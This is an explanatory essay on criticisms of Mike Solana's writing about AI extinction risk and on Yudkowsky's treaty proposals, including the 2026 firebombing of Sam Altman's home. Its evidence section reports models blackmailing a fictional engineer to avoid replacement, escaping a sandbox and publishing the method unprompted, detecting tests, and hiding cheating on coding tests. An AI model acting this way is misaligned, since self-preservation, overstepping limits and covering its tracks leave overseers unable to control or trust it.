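# Criticisms of Mike Solana's writing on AI risk, and his replies

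## Who is Mike Solana, and what does he say about AI risk?

Mike Solana is an American writer and technology executive. He is chief marketing officer of Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, and the founder and editor-in-chief of Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology, politics and culture. Since 2023 he has attacked at length the people who think advanced AI could kill everyone. He calls them "doomers" and "decels", and he treats effective altruism, a charitable movement that supports some of their work, as a cult. His critics say that he caricatures the case for AI risk, ignores its technical substance, attacks people instead of their arguments and is paid by a firm with a stake in the outcome.

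Solana graduated from Boston University with a degree in English in 2007. He started a podcast, *Problematic*, in March 2020 and a newsletter soon after, with money from Founders Fund and Thiel. The newsletter grew into Pirate Wires, which now has several editors and more than 100,000 subscribers. He kept his day job and still held both titles at the time of *Michael Solana and Mary Harrington*, a 2026 Socrates in the City interview.

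Pirate Wires publishes both reporting and combative opinion. In an unfriendly account of the pro-technology media, Longreads (2024) said the publication's targets included the public health official Anthony Fauci, the former Reddit chief Ellen Pao, Disney, diversity activists at Google and the head of NPR. Solana's columns mix argument with insults, swearing and self-mockery, often in the same sentence, so readers have to work out which parts he means. In a 2022 column, he wondered whether an image generator had released a demon, said this was not his point, and still left the question open at the end.

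### Doomers, rationalists and effective altruists

During the fight over a California AI bill, Fortune (2024) described "doomers" as pessimists who want guardrails against an alleged existential risk from AI, and contrasted them with "accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Solana usually uses "doomer" more narrowly, for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. "Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow AI development. Many of the people he has in mind dislike both words.

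Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, fits even the narrow definition. According to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

The person Solana writes about most is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Yudkowsky argues that a machine much more intelligent than people would pursue whatever goals its training happened to produce, that nobody knows how to make those goals the intended ones, and that humanity would probably not survive as a result. Researchers use the term "alignment" for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

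The rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI. Effective altruism started from charity, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes it as a movement that tries to get the most good out of each philanthropic dollar. Part of the movement works on AI risk, and many people belong to both groups, but an effective altruist can spend a career on malaria and never think about AI. Solana tends to write as if the two groups were a single religion led by Yudkowsky.

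### Early essays, 2014 to early 2023

Solana was criticizing fear of technology before he began criticizing doomers. In August 2014 he wrote an essay for WIRED titled "Stop Writing Dystopian Sci-Fi—It's Making Us All Fear Technology". His novel *Citizen Sim: Cradle of the Stars* came out the same year.

Four years later, in *Rorschach* (2018), he turned from the storytellers to their audience. He opened by saying that he did not fear artificial intelligence, only the people who fear it. He imagined a machine that has desires and is just clever enough to make itself cleverer. Each improvement would make the next one easier, he wrote, so a machine born on a Tuesday might be twice as intelligent as the cleverest human in history by Wednesday and omnipotent by Friday. A labradoodle cannot understand its owner's motives, and Solana put the gap between people and such a machine at a thousand times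 the gap between dog and owner, an estimate he called conservative. He concluded that people who expect the machine to be a murderer are projecting, like a patient who sees a killing in an inkblot, because the only mind each of us knows from the inside is our own. He exempted people who had never thought hard about it and had picked up the fear from their neighbours or the media.

The premise that nobody can know what such a machine would want also implies that nobody can know it would be kind. One of the scenarios Solana lists, in which the machine hardly notices humanity and people are in its way, doesn't depend on projecting human malice onto the machine. It is also much closer to Yudkowsky's worry than the angry god of the films is.

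In the summer of 2022, DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion gave the public a way to make pictures from written descriptions. That September, Solana published an essay about them in Pirate Wires titled *Demonic*. Much of the essay expresses delight at what such tools could do. He imagined training a model on everything he had ever written, feeding it outlines, and finishing in an hour what used to take him ten or twelve. He also imagined comic-book writers who knew no artists illustrating their own scripts, and viewers ordering new seasons of *Stranger Things* thirty years after the finale.

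The essay then turns to Solana's worries, which do not include extinction. He asked whether AI companies were paying the artists whose work had trained the models, and whether an artist could opt out. He developed his worry about culture furthest. If a machine does adequate work at a thousandth of the price, he argued, talented people will stay out of the trade, and later models will keep learning from human work made decades earlier, when it still paid. Culture would then stagnate even as output grew enormously. He thought the engineers deserved parades, and he asked everyone to proceed with "some caution". He wrote the essay partly to answer an AI enthusiast who had scolded him for a mild joke on Twitter, saying he had failed to find the positive spin.

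A few months later, in *Chaos (A Future History of Artificial Intelligence)*, he set out the most lasting worry in his writing. He thought existing AI was nowhere near able to end the world by accident, but that the people building it had no coherent plan for it. He expected upheaval to no particular end, with robot lawyers, teachers and content moderators that would seem impartial but reflect choices made by humans. An AI judge, for instance, can only learn from earlier interpretations of the law, and a person has to decide whether it learns from Antonin Scalia or Ketanji Brown Jackson. He faulted the "techno optimists" for failing to describe an appealing future with advanced AI. He called AI "a centralizing technology" because it was very expensive and in few hands, so the alignment that mattered to him was between the men who control the machines and everyone else.

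That conclusion depends on when extinction might happen. Solana felt he could set the risk aside because even those he called the most ardent doomsayers thought it was some way off. In his half-joking paraphrase of Yudkowsky, it was at least five years or so away, which is soon for a risk that serious.

### The 2023 polemics, and what he concedes

The tone changed that spring, when Yudkowsky published an essay in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and for a willingness to enforce it by airstrike. Solana replied in April with *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, telling people who talk this way that they sounded like lunatics and would get someone killed. In November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then failed to keep him out. Solana blamed a "decel cult" in *OpenAI, the Complete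 Story*. Platformer noted that two of the directors had indeed worked in effective altruism.

Solana's position is more complicated than these two pieces made it look. Late in the April essay, he wrote: "I do think there's a great deal of risk inherent of AI." He added that he had been writing about it for about a year, which annoyed what he called atheistic AI utopia people. He also sympathized with the broad doomer critique that it is dangerous and stupid to build something fundamentally incomprehensible. He wanted AI developers to be far more transparent about their goals and long-term strategy. He suspected that they did not have much of either, and he called that a problem.

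Earlier in the same piece, Solana concedes a larger point to Yudkowsky, agreeing that a sufficiently advanced AI would be too intelligent for anyone to predict and might want things we can't imagine. In 2018 he had used this unpredictability to discredit people who feared AI, but by 2023 he was calling it "the problem".

Solana's position commits him to little in practice. He asks only for transparency, and he proposes no law or test that would bring it about. He also says that real evidence of an impending apocalypse could change his mind, but he doesn't say what such evidence would look like. Whether to wait for that evidence is more central to his disagreement with Yudkowsky than the airstrikes are. Yudkowsky argues that by the time anyone has such proof, it will be too late to use it. Solana answers that nobody should risk a nuclear war over a catastrophe that remains speculative, and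 one can hold that view while taking the risk from AI seriously.

Solana also expressed doubt in the November essay, continuing a theme from *Chaos*. He had cheered Altman's return along with most of the industry, but he asked why technologists who disliked concentrated power had spent the week rooting for Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate partner. He guessed, without sounding happy about it, that a giant corporation was "probably" still a better master for the technology than the board had been.

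### From 2024 to 2026

*The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* appeared in Pirate Wires in 2024 and opposed a California bill that would have regulated the most advanced AI models. Its writer, the policy writer Dean W. Ball, objected that unelected officials would set vague safety guidelines and that developers would be liable for major crimes other people committed with their models. The headline summary presented Wiener, the bill's sponsor, as the defender of "effective altruists' position". Solana edits Pirate Wires, so the article is fair evidence of the publication's position, though the arguments are Ball's.

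His remarks from the following year are milder. In a May 2025 interview, he dismissed most AI predictions as noise because forecasters have too much to gain from strong claims. He also described his first moment of genuine concern about AI risk. According to TBPN Digest's *Mike Solana on DC culture shock, the Ezra Klein 'abundance' rebrand* (2025), a summary based on a fragmentary transcript, it came when he watched a chatbot confirm the delusions of grandeur of a user who seemed to be mentally ill. The digest contrasts this sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, with misalignment. But many alignment researchers would count a chatbot that flatters such a user, against its developer's wishes, as a small alignment failure that has already happened. His account also seems at odds with his April 2023 essay, in which he claimed to see a great deal of risk, though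 perhaps that earlier worry was intellectual.

In April 2026, attackers struck Sam Altman's home in San Francisco twice in three days, first with a Molotov cocktail and then with gunfire, and the authorities attributed the first attack to hatred of AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*. Solana had warned three years earlier that doomer rhetoric would get someone killed. The attack does not by itself confirm his warning, because people can hate AI without believing it will cause human extinction. This time Solana criticized the press, arguing that anyone who shared photographs of the house while the attacks were in the news was contributing to violence, according to The AI Daily Brief. In the Socrates in the City interview, he also discussed the "Luigi Left" as a sign that Americans are growing more tolerant of political violence.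 The term is his name for the people who made a folk hero of Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive.

Some of Pirate Wires' AI coverage is lighter. At the end of that April, Pirate Wires (2026) ran an item about OpenAI repeatedly telling a new model to stop bringing up goblins and raccoons.

In August 2026 Solana mocked the anti-AI movement in a post, and in the autumn he argued in another that fear of extinction implies optimism about AI's power. The argument has some merit, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone must think it will be powerful. Some of the loudest warnings also come from the people building it. Fortune (2026) reported that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. But Hubinger also wrote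 that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Solana's sense of "optimism" describes Hubinger's view of what AI will be able to do, but not his fairly grim view of the consequences. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned, and was not answering Solana.

### Who makes the four objections

Some of the critics whose arguments apply to Solana's writing name him, while others were responding to someone else.

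The charge of caricature depends mostly on the TIME essay. After it was published, Yudkowsky explained to a general audience, on Twitter and on Lex Fridman's podcast, what he was and was not proposing. Solana mentioned these explanations in his April piece and called them an attempt to obfuscate.

AI safety researchers often complain that dismissive sceptics in general skip the technical substance, and the complaint could apply to Solana. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might build artificial life by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory, Solana replied only that this is basically magic.

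The most pointed recent complaint about personal attacks was aimed at the psychologist Steven Pinker, not Solana. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the prominent rationalist blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker had denied making personal attacks and said that his main contribution was a set of reasonable arguments. Longreads does name Solana, but its complaint is about how Pirate Wires treats its enemies in general.

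Critics have challenged Solana most directly over conflicts of interest. In "The Most Opinionated Man in America", an October 2024 profile for The Atlantic, Christopher Beam suggested that Silicon Valley money might have too much influence on Pirate Wires. Solana maintained that the company is fully independent.

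## Does Solana misstate the arguments he attacks?

The charge of caricature is easiest to check against *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, because Solana wrote it about one short article by Yudkowsky. The article appeared in TIME on March 29, 2023, the same day that an open letter asked AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. Solana replied the following week, after Yudkowsky had posted two sets of clarifications.

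### The chatbot and the airstrikes

Solana misstates Yudkowsky's TIME article when he introduces it as an argument that a higher risk of nuclear war would be better than the release of OpenAI's latest chatbot. GPT-4 was already on the market, and Yudkowsky didn't ask OpenAI to withdraw it. He warned about a future system much more intelligent than people, and he wanted to stop the large training runs that might produce one. He was weighing the risk of nuclear war against the death of everyone on Earth.

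The line changes the argument a good deal, though Solana jokes constantly and perhaps nobody should read it as a summary. If only a chatbot is at stake, Yudkowsky is plainly mad and there is nothing left to discuss. In Solana's defence, the proposal would have affected chatbots too. Yudkowsky wanted to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialized chips used for training, and to cap computing power and lower the cap over the years, so many later chatbots would never have existed.

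Solana is much more careful when he lists Yudkowsky's proposals a few paragraphs later. He correctly reports the first two, an indefinite worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and the closure of the large GPU clusters. However, he added the words "whatever it takes here" to the second. He describes the third as tracking GPU sales and launching airstrikes on any country that tries to build new clusters, including nuclear powers.

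Yudkowsky's version had more conditions. He called for immediate multinational agreements. He said that if intelligence then showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Solana's list leaves out the agreement and replaces a willingness to strike a datacenter with a strike on a country.

On two points, though, Solana is close to the text. Yudkowsky did mean to include nuclear powers. He also proposed that data centres could be destroyed in countries that had never signed the treaty, as well as in those that had signed it and cheated. Two days later, he acknowledged that this was extraordinary, because most international agreements bind only their signatories. He offered Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

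Solana also quotes the most alarming passage accurately and at length, so readers who find it appalling are reacting to what Yudkowsky wrote. In it, Yudkowsky says that diplomats should openly rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear countries should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

### What Yudkowsky said afterwards

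Yudkowsky's first clarification, on March 30, was about the word "violence". He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about the force behind his treaty so that honest opponents could argue the treaty didn't justify that force. He thought it hysterical to describe a call for law as a call for violence.

The next day he wrote that he had not proposed nuclear strikes and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He did want governments to accept the risk that a country might answer a conventional strike on its data centre with nuclear weapons. He also wanted the allies to announce their position well in advance, because wars have started when one country misjudged what another would fight over. He added that he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan.

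Solana calls this obfuscation and says he refuses to "politely pretend" the words were never spoken. That reply is strange, since Yudkowsky had not asked anyone to pretend that. He quoted the sentence about nuclear risk again, explained it and defended it. His clarifications rule out some readings of the article, such as a nuclear first strike, but Solana could have accepted them all and kept his main objection, that the plan was insane.

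Three years later, after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) was still complaining about misquotation. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he accused some accelerationists of inventing a quotation in which he called for "bombing datacenters", a phrase he says he never used. He did not name Solana, whose piece fits the complaint only in part. Solana's headline and subtitle use almost that phrase, but as a paraphrase, and he prints the real sentence further down. However, his subtitle says doomers suggest that "we start bombing data centers", which makes a last resort sound like a first step. He also repeats "ROGUE DATACENTER" in capitals to ridicule it, though "rogue" limits the proposal to a site defying a ban that other countries are keeping.

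Yudkowsky has had to take back a worse statement. In the comments under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader recalled a podcast on which Yudkowsky had imagined a treaty committing the United States and China to use nuclear weapons. In a reply quoted there, the writer, evidently Yudkowsky, says that he was speaking off the cuff before he had made any serious policy proposal, and that he recants and apologizes. Solana did not mention the podcast in April 2023, though it would have been better evidence for him than the chatbot.

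Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the proposal more specific in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without monitoring by an international body, much as nuclear inspectors monitor reactors. Countries would have to be ready to bomb unregistered data centres even at some risk of nuclear war, because, they write, "datacenters can kill more people than nuclear weapons". Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, summarized their aim as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research.

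Yudkowsky's description in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is similar. Governments would gather the expensive chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. He imagines that North Korea, which he says has around fifty nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He thinks diplomats should then tell its government to shut the site down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear strike, but he would not let the fear of one decide the matter.

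The later versions support Solana's criticism more strongly because their threshold of eight GPUs, roughly one server, is far lower than the "large" clusters of the TIME article. They also make the missing agreement harder to overlook, because the whole scheme depends on international supervision.

### Is the danger "magic"?

Solana complains that Yudkowsky mostly avoids describing the danger that is supposed to justify his proposals. Solana picks out only the sentence about an AI "confined to the internet" that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, and calls it magic.

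That sentence illustrates one step of a longer argument. Yudkowsky supposes that companies will build a system far better than people at working out how to achieve its goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody can interpret, so he expects the system to end up with goals its makers didn't intend. It might understand what its makers want and still not share their goals. He compares this to human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, even though people who now understand this still use contraception.

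A system with such goals would not need to hate people to harm them. They would be in its way, or made of material it could use. Being more capable than people, it would probably find a way to get what it wanted that they had not thought of. In TIME, Yudkowsky compared humanity's position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish 15. A spectator can be confident that the child will lose without knowing which move will win. Yudkowsky added that humanity would get only one attempt at the problem, because nobody would survive a serious mistake to learn from it.

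Yudkowsky uses the DNA example to show that being "confined to the internet" might not limit an AI much. The example is speculative, and Solana is entitled to find it far-fetched, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he asks readers to picture armies of flying drones instead, and says that other technologies would be more dangerous but would take longer to explain.

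That said, an argument that relies on unforeseen means can be too easy to defend, because any example a sceptic refutes can be called only an illustration. There are also good reasons to doubt that intelligence is enough. The cleverest people do not run the world, and even an excellent plan needs materials, experiments and time. Chess, unlike the work of laboratories and governments, is a closed game with fixed rules and every piece in view. Solana's "magic" may be shorthand for some of these points, but he doesn't spell them out.

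The omission matters because Solana has already accepted that an advanced AI would be unpredictable and, in passing, defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as genius plus wanting things. He doesn't explain why a being with unknown desires and superior abilities would leave people alive. He might think that training will produce decent goals, that developers will catch bad ones in time, or that nobody will build such a system for a century, and any of these would be an answer. Instead, he moves on to the airstrikes, which he calls the only violence in the scenario that isn't speculative.

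Solana begins to answer near the end of the piece, where he says he is sure that a very powerful mirror exists, trained on human language and able to do most legal work. A mirror has no desires, so on this view the systems of 2023 lacked the desires that make AGI dangerous. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, and Yudkowsky was not claiming that GPT-4 would kill anyone. But we can't infer from it what companies will build later, and by late 2026 they were selling agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

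Solana also points out that Yudkowsky had no inside knowledge of OpenAI and was playing with the same chatbot as everyone else. The argument about goals doesn't depend on inside knowledge, although the lack of it might reasonably lower confidence in Yudkowsky's timing. Solana's point is also weaker now, because people with inside knowledge have since raised the alarm. Fortune reported that Anthropic employees including Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon. Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

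### Edward Teller and the burning atmosphere

Solana offers one historical argument. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Solana, Arthur Compton argued that work should stop even if the risk was minuscule. The work continued, and now we have nuclear power. Solana admits this is a single anecdote, but says the people predicting an AI apocalypse have none.

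Solana leaves out how the physicists stopped worrying. Teller feared that the heat of a bomb would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and spreading the reaction. For that to happen, fusion would have to release energy faster than the hot gas lost it, mainly as radiation. Hans Bethe checked the numbers in 1942 and concluded that the reaction could not sustain itself. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the case more fully in a 1946 Los Alamos report. They chose assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the gas would lose energy faster than fusion released it, though they recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were thin.

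Compton's position also differed from the one Solana gives him. In his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, he recalled deciding that nobody should make the bomb without a firm and reliable conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The work continued because the calculations met that condition, but Solana tells the story as though everyone had ignored him.

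The case partly supports Solana, because it shows that intelligent people can frighten one another with a calculation that turns out to be wrong when somebody checks it. A brilliant man imagined the end of the world, and his colleagues found the mistake themselves, without a moratorium or an airstrike.

The example helps Solana's critics more than it helps him. The physicists could settle the question because they knew which quantities to compare, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for a machine more intelligent than its makers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is over thirty thousand times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton, but it is one researcher's judgement, so comparing it with a physical calculation is a little unfair to Solana. Still, the lack of a calculation is itself a reason for concern if one accepts Compton's rule, which required a good reason to believe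 the bomb was safe before anyone set it off.

Nuclear power is also an odd place for the story to end in an essay about the danger of nuclear war. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the same history in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He writes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting the bomb. Inspections and treaties slowed the spread far more than those people had expected, without a dictatorship.

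### What would count as evidence?

Many sceptics share some version of Solana's demand for "real evidence of actual, impending, literal apocalypse". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), answering critics who said that their AI work would destroy the world, noted that the AI safety community has no standard argument to reply to. They treated *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as the closest thing to one, and objected that a book with that title should be full of evidence but relies largely on theory and parables. They were responding to a whole book and Solana to a magazine article, so their criticism is fuller than his.

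AI companies have disclosed a good deal since April 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. The scenario left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and no real person was involved.

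The following April, a version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. By Anthropic's account, a tester had told the model to try to escape, but the model then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky adds that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them. Some have cheated on a coding test and then removed the evidence.

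These incidents show that models sometimes do things their makers did not intend and find methods their makers did not foresee. Yudkowsky's argument relies on both claims, and Solana passed over them when he said "magic". People can now check them against real cases, though in systems much weaker than the one Yudkowsky fears. The incidents are not evidence of an impending apocalypse. A model that threatens a fictional engineer has not shown that it has a lasting goal of its own or that it could survive without the company that runs it.

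A sceptic can look at the same record and stay sceptical. In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan discussed what the rogue-agent incidents did and did not show. Kaplan, who was not speaking for Solana, still thinks that the doomers are mistaken and that the real risks lie elsewhere.

Solana's high standard of proof also has historical precedent. One commenter under *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who broadly agreed with Yudkowsky, observed that governments have rarely restrained a dangerous technology without a clear demonstration of the harm. Governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer once the evidence was unambiguous. Another commenter noted that the nuclear non-proliferation regime came after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. But governments can't wait for extinction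 to be demonstrated, because nobody would be left to regulate afterwards.

Governments can act against AI models over threats much less severe than human extinction, and without airstrikes. TNW also reports that in June 2026 the White House used national security authority to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide.

Solana does not appear to have said publicly whether any of these disclosures counts as the evidence he asked for, and if not, why not. The closest he has come is a 2025 remark about a chatbot that fed a user's delusions, a case that worried him.

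## Does Solana answer AI safety advocates or only attack their motives?

Solana's 2023 essays contain some arguments about the danger of AI, such as the story of Edward Teller and the burning atmosphere, but they focus more on the people who believe in it. He says these people fear AI partly to look clever, would turn violent if they meant what they said, and belong to a doomsday cult. These arguments are ad hominem because they target the person making a claim instead of the claim. Such arguments are often fallacies, though a speaker's motives are sometimes worth knowing.

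### When motives count as evidence

Suppose an engineer who hates the mayor publishes calculations showing that the mayor's new bridge will collapse. Her grudge doesn't affect whether the calculations are right, and other engineers can check them, so dismissing them because of it would be a fallacy. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis named a version of this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy whose mother wins an argument about triangles by telling his father that he only holds his view because he is a man. Lewis's rule was to show that someone is wrong before explaining how he came to be wrong.

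If the engineer publishes no calculations and only says that the bridge looks unsafe to her, people have to rely on her word, so her grudge matters. Her warning is evidence only if she is more likely to give it about a bad bridge than about a good one. Say an honest engineer would warn people about 90 percent of bad bridges and 30 percent of good ones. Her warning should triple the odds that this bridge is bad. If spite would make her warn people 90 percent of the time whether the bridge was good or bad, her warning should leave the odds unchanged rather than lower them, because a biased witness can still be right.

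In arguing for AI risk, Yudkowsky has published his reasoning about training and goals, which readers can judge without trusting him. But when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent, he is asking people to trust his judgement, and so are the experts who sign open letters. If Solana is right about motives, the estimates and signatures are weaker evidence, but Yudkowsky's reasoning is unaffected.

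### Fear of AI as a way to look clever

In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, Solana says believing that AI will kill everyone has become "a tech industry intelligence signal". He reasons that because AI is the purest example of intelligence, fearing it in public hints at a special understanding of intelligence. He translates "we're all going to die" as "I'm one of the smart ones who gets it", though he also allows for some "earnest trepidation".

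Solana also says that people with a reputation for thoughtfulness have to protect it, so they treated Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes as going a bit too far but in the right direction. He jokes that rejecting it outright is easier for him because he never had such a reputation.

Some of this is probably true. People hold fashionable opinions about most things, and young programmers in San Francisco are unlikely to be an exception. If sceptics were keeping quiet to avoid looking stupid, agreement within the industry would also be weaker evidence than it seemed. But Solana supports the claim with a single post by someone he generally likes. He also says elsewhere in the same essay that the industry widely ridiculed the open letter calling for a pause, so mocking people who worry about AI can't have been very risky.

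The theory also fits some believers badly. Yudkowsky took up the subject in the early 2000s, when it was more likely to get him laughed at than admired. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google a month after Solana's essay to speak freely about the dangers. He had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so he had little need to prove that he was clever.

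Someone who believes in AI risk and cares only about status may still be repeating a sound argument. Mockery can also win status among people who admire it, but that doesn't mean Solana is wrong about AI.

### Would people who believed it turn to violence?

Solana next compares AI risk to abortion, which he considers wrong but a grey area, though he is pro-choice. He writes that he never really believed most of the people who call abortion murder, and that only those who planted pipe bombs at clinics seemed to mean it. He asks the others, if a factory down the block were killing newborn babies, "why weren't you planting pipe bombs too?" He applies the same test to AI. He doesn't expect Yudkowsky to attack the engineers down the block, because Yudkowsky responds to the end of the world mostly by going on podcasts.

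The test relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from their conduct rather than their words. Solana concludes that even the average expert doomer is "incurably moderate" and that many supposedly rational people say things they clearly don't believe. He says this alone "calls most of their prescription into question".

Conduct is a good test of a belief when the belief alone would be enough to change how someone acts. Solana's other example, climate doomers who buy waterfront property on Martha's Vineyard, works fairly well, because a buyer who expects the sea to take the house would expect to lose money. But believing in the danger isn't enough to make someone plant a bomb. They would also have to think that killing people is permissible and would help. William Lloyd Garrison, who considered slavery a monstrous crime and campaigned against it for more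 than thirty years, would be a hypocrite by Solana's test because he rejected violence on principle for most of that time.

Violence is also unlikely to work. Burning down one company's office would not stop its competitors in the United States or China. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, several people who work on AI risk said this publicly, though none of them was answering Solana. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Populism Turns Violent* (2026) quoted the researcher David Krueger as saying that terrorism would discredit the movement and justify crackdowns on dissent. Nate Soares said that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists.

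An anonymous accelerationist, quoted in the same newsletter, objected that thinking violence is ineffective is different from not wanting it. The worry is reasonable, because someone who rejects murder only because it would backfire might change their mind about one that wouldn't. The writer Jordan Schachtel went further, asking what moral framework would let a person who believed in an existential threat do no more than write op-eds.

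One answer is that most moral frameworks forbid murder even when a great deal is at stake. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, gave this answer in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, where he said violence is wrong "regardless of what cause someone believes they're serving". Yudkowsky gave another in a 2008 essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. He argued that people are good at persuading themselves that a terrible act would be for the best, so anyone who reaches that conclusion should distrust it and keep to the rule. He later supported airstrikes by governments to enforce a treaty, which he distinguishes from private violence.

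Peaceful conduct can also show what someone believes. Soares has stopped saving for retirement, which will leave him with much less money in old age if he is wrong. Hubinger's conduct is harder to interpret, since he works for a company that builds the technology he fears. He may feel the danger less strongly than his estimate suggests, or he may think he can reduce it more by working there.

Solana's last step fails even if he is right about the advocates' sincerity, because a warning can be true even though the person giving it may not have taken it to heart. A father who smokes is still telling his children the truth when he says that smoking kills.

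### "You're going to get someone killed"

Solana ended the April 2023 essay by warning that there is no shortage of "crazy people" looking for a reason to do something crazy, and that talk of airstrikes and extinction might provide one. He acknowledged that AI doomers had historically avoided calls for violence.

Three years later, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. No one was injured at either place. The Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quoted a document officers found on him that discussed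 "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

California charged Moreno-Gama with crimes including the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors added explosives and firearm charges. He pleaded not guilty in state court on May 5, the Associated Press (2026) reported. His public defender says he had acute psychosis and is now receiving treatment. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, or treatment instead of prosecution. His lawyers were not seeking diversion then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

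About two years earlier, Moreno-Gama had joined the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) reported that in December he told the server it was "time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him he could be banned for urging violence.

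PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, condemned the attack. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Dean Ball, who had written against California's AI bill for Pirate Wires, thought such condemnations sounded like the "not financial advice" disclaimers attached to investment tips. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of these groups, told Fortune (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that PauseAI's Holly Elmore never advocates violence but "is raising the stakes about doom". Elmore said that PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views.

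Solana's warning now looks fairly accurate. Nobody died, but the suspect allegedly meant to kill, had written about extinction and, according to his own lawyer, was severely ill. Solana had predicted that sort of attacker. His reported comment at the time was about the sharing of photographs of Altman's house, and he does not appear to have claimed publicly that events had proved him right.

The passages that authorities quoted from the document are more awkward for Solana's argument about sincerity. Its writer says that if he advocates killing, he must "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". Solana had proposed nearly the same test when he wrote that he believed only the people with the pipe bombs. He meant to expose hypocrites, and the attacker may never have read him. But a writer who worries about unstable readers has a good reason not to tell them that peaceful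 advocates are insincere.

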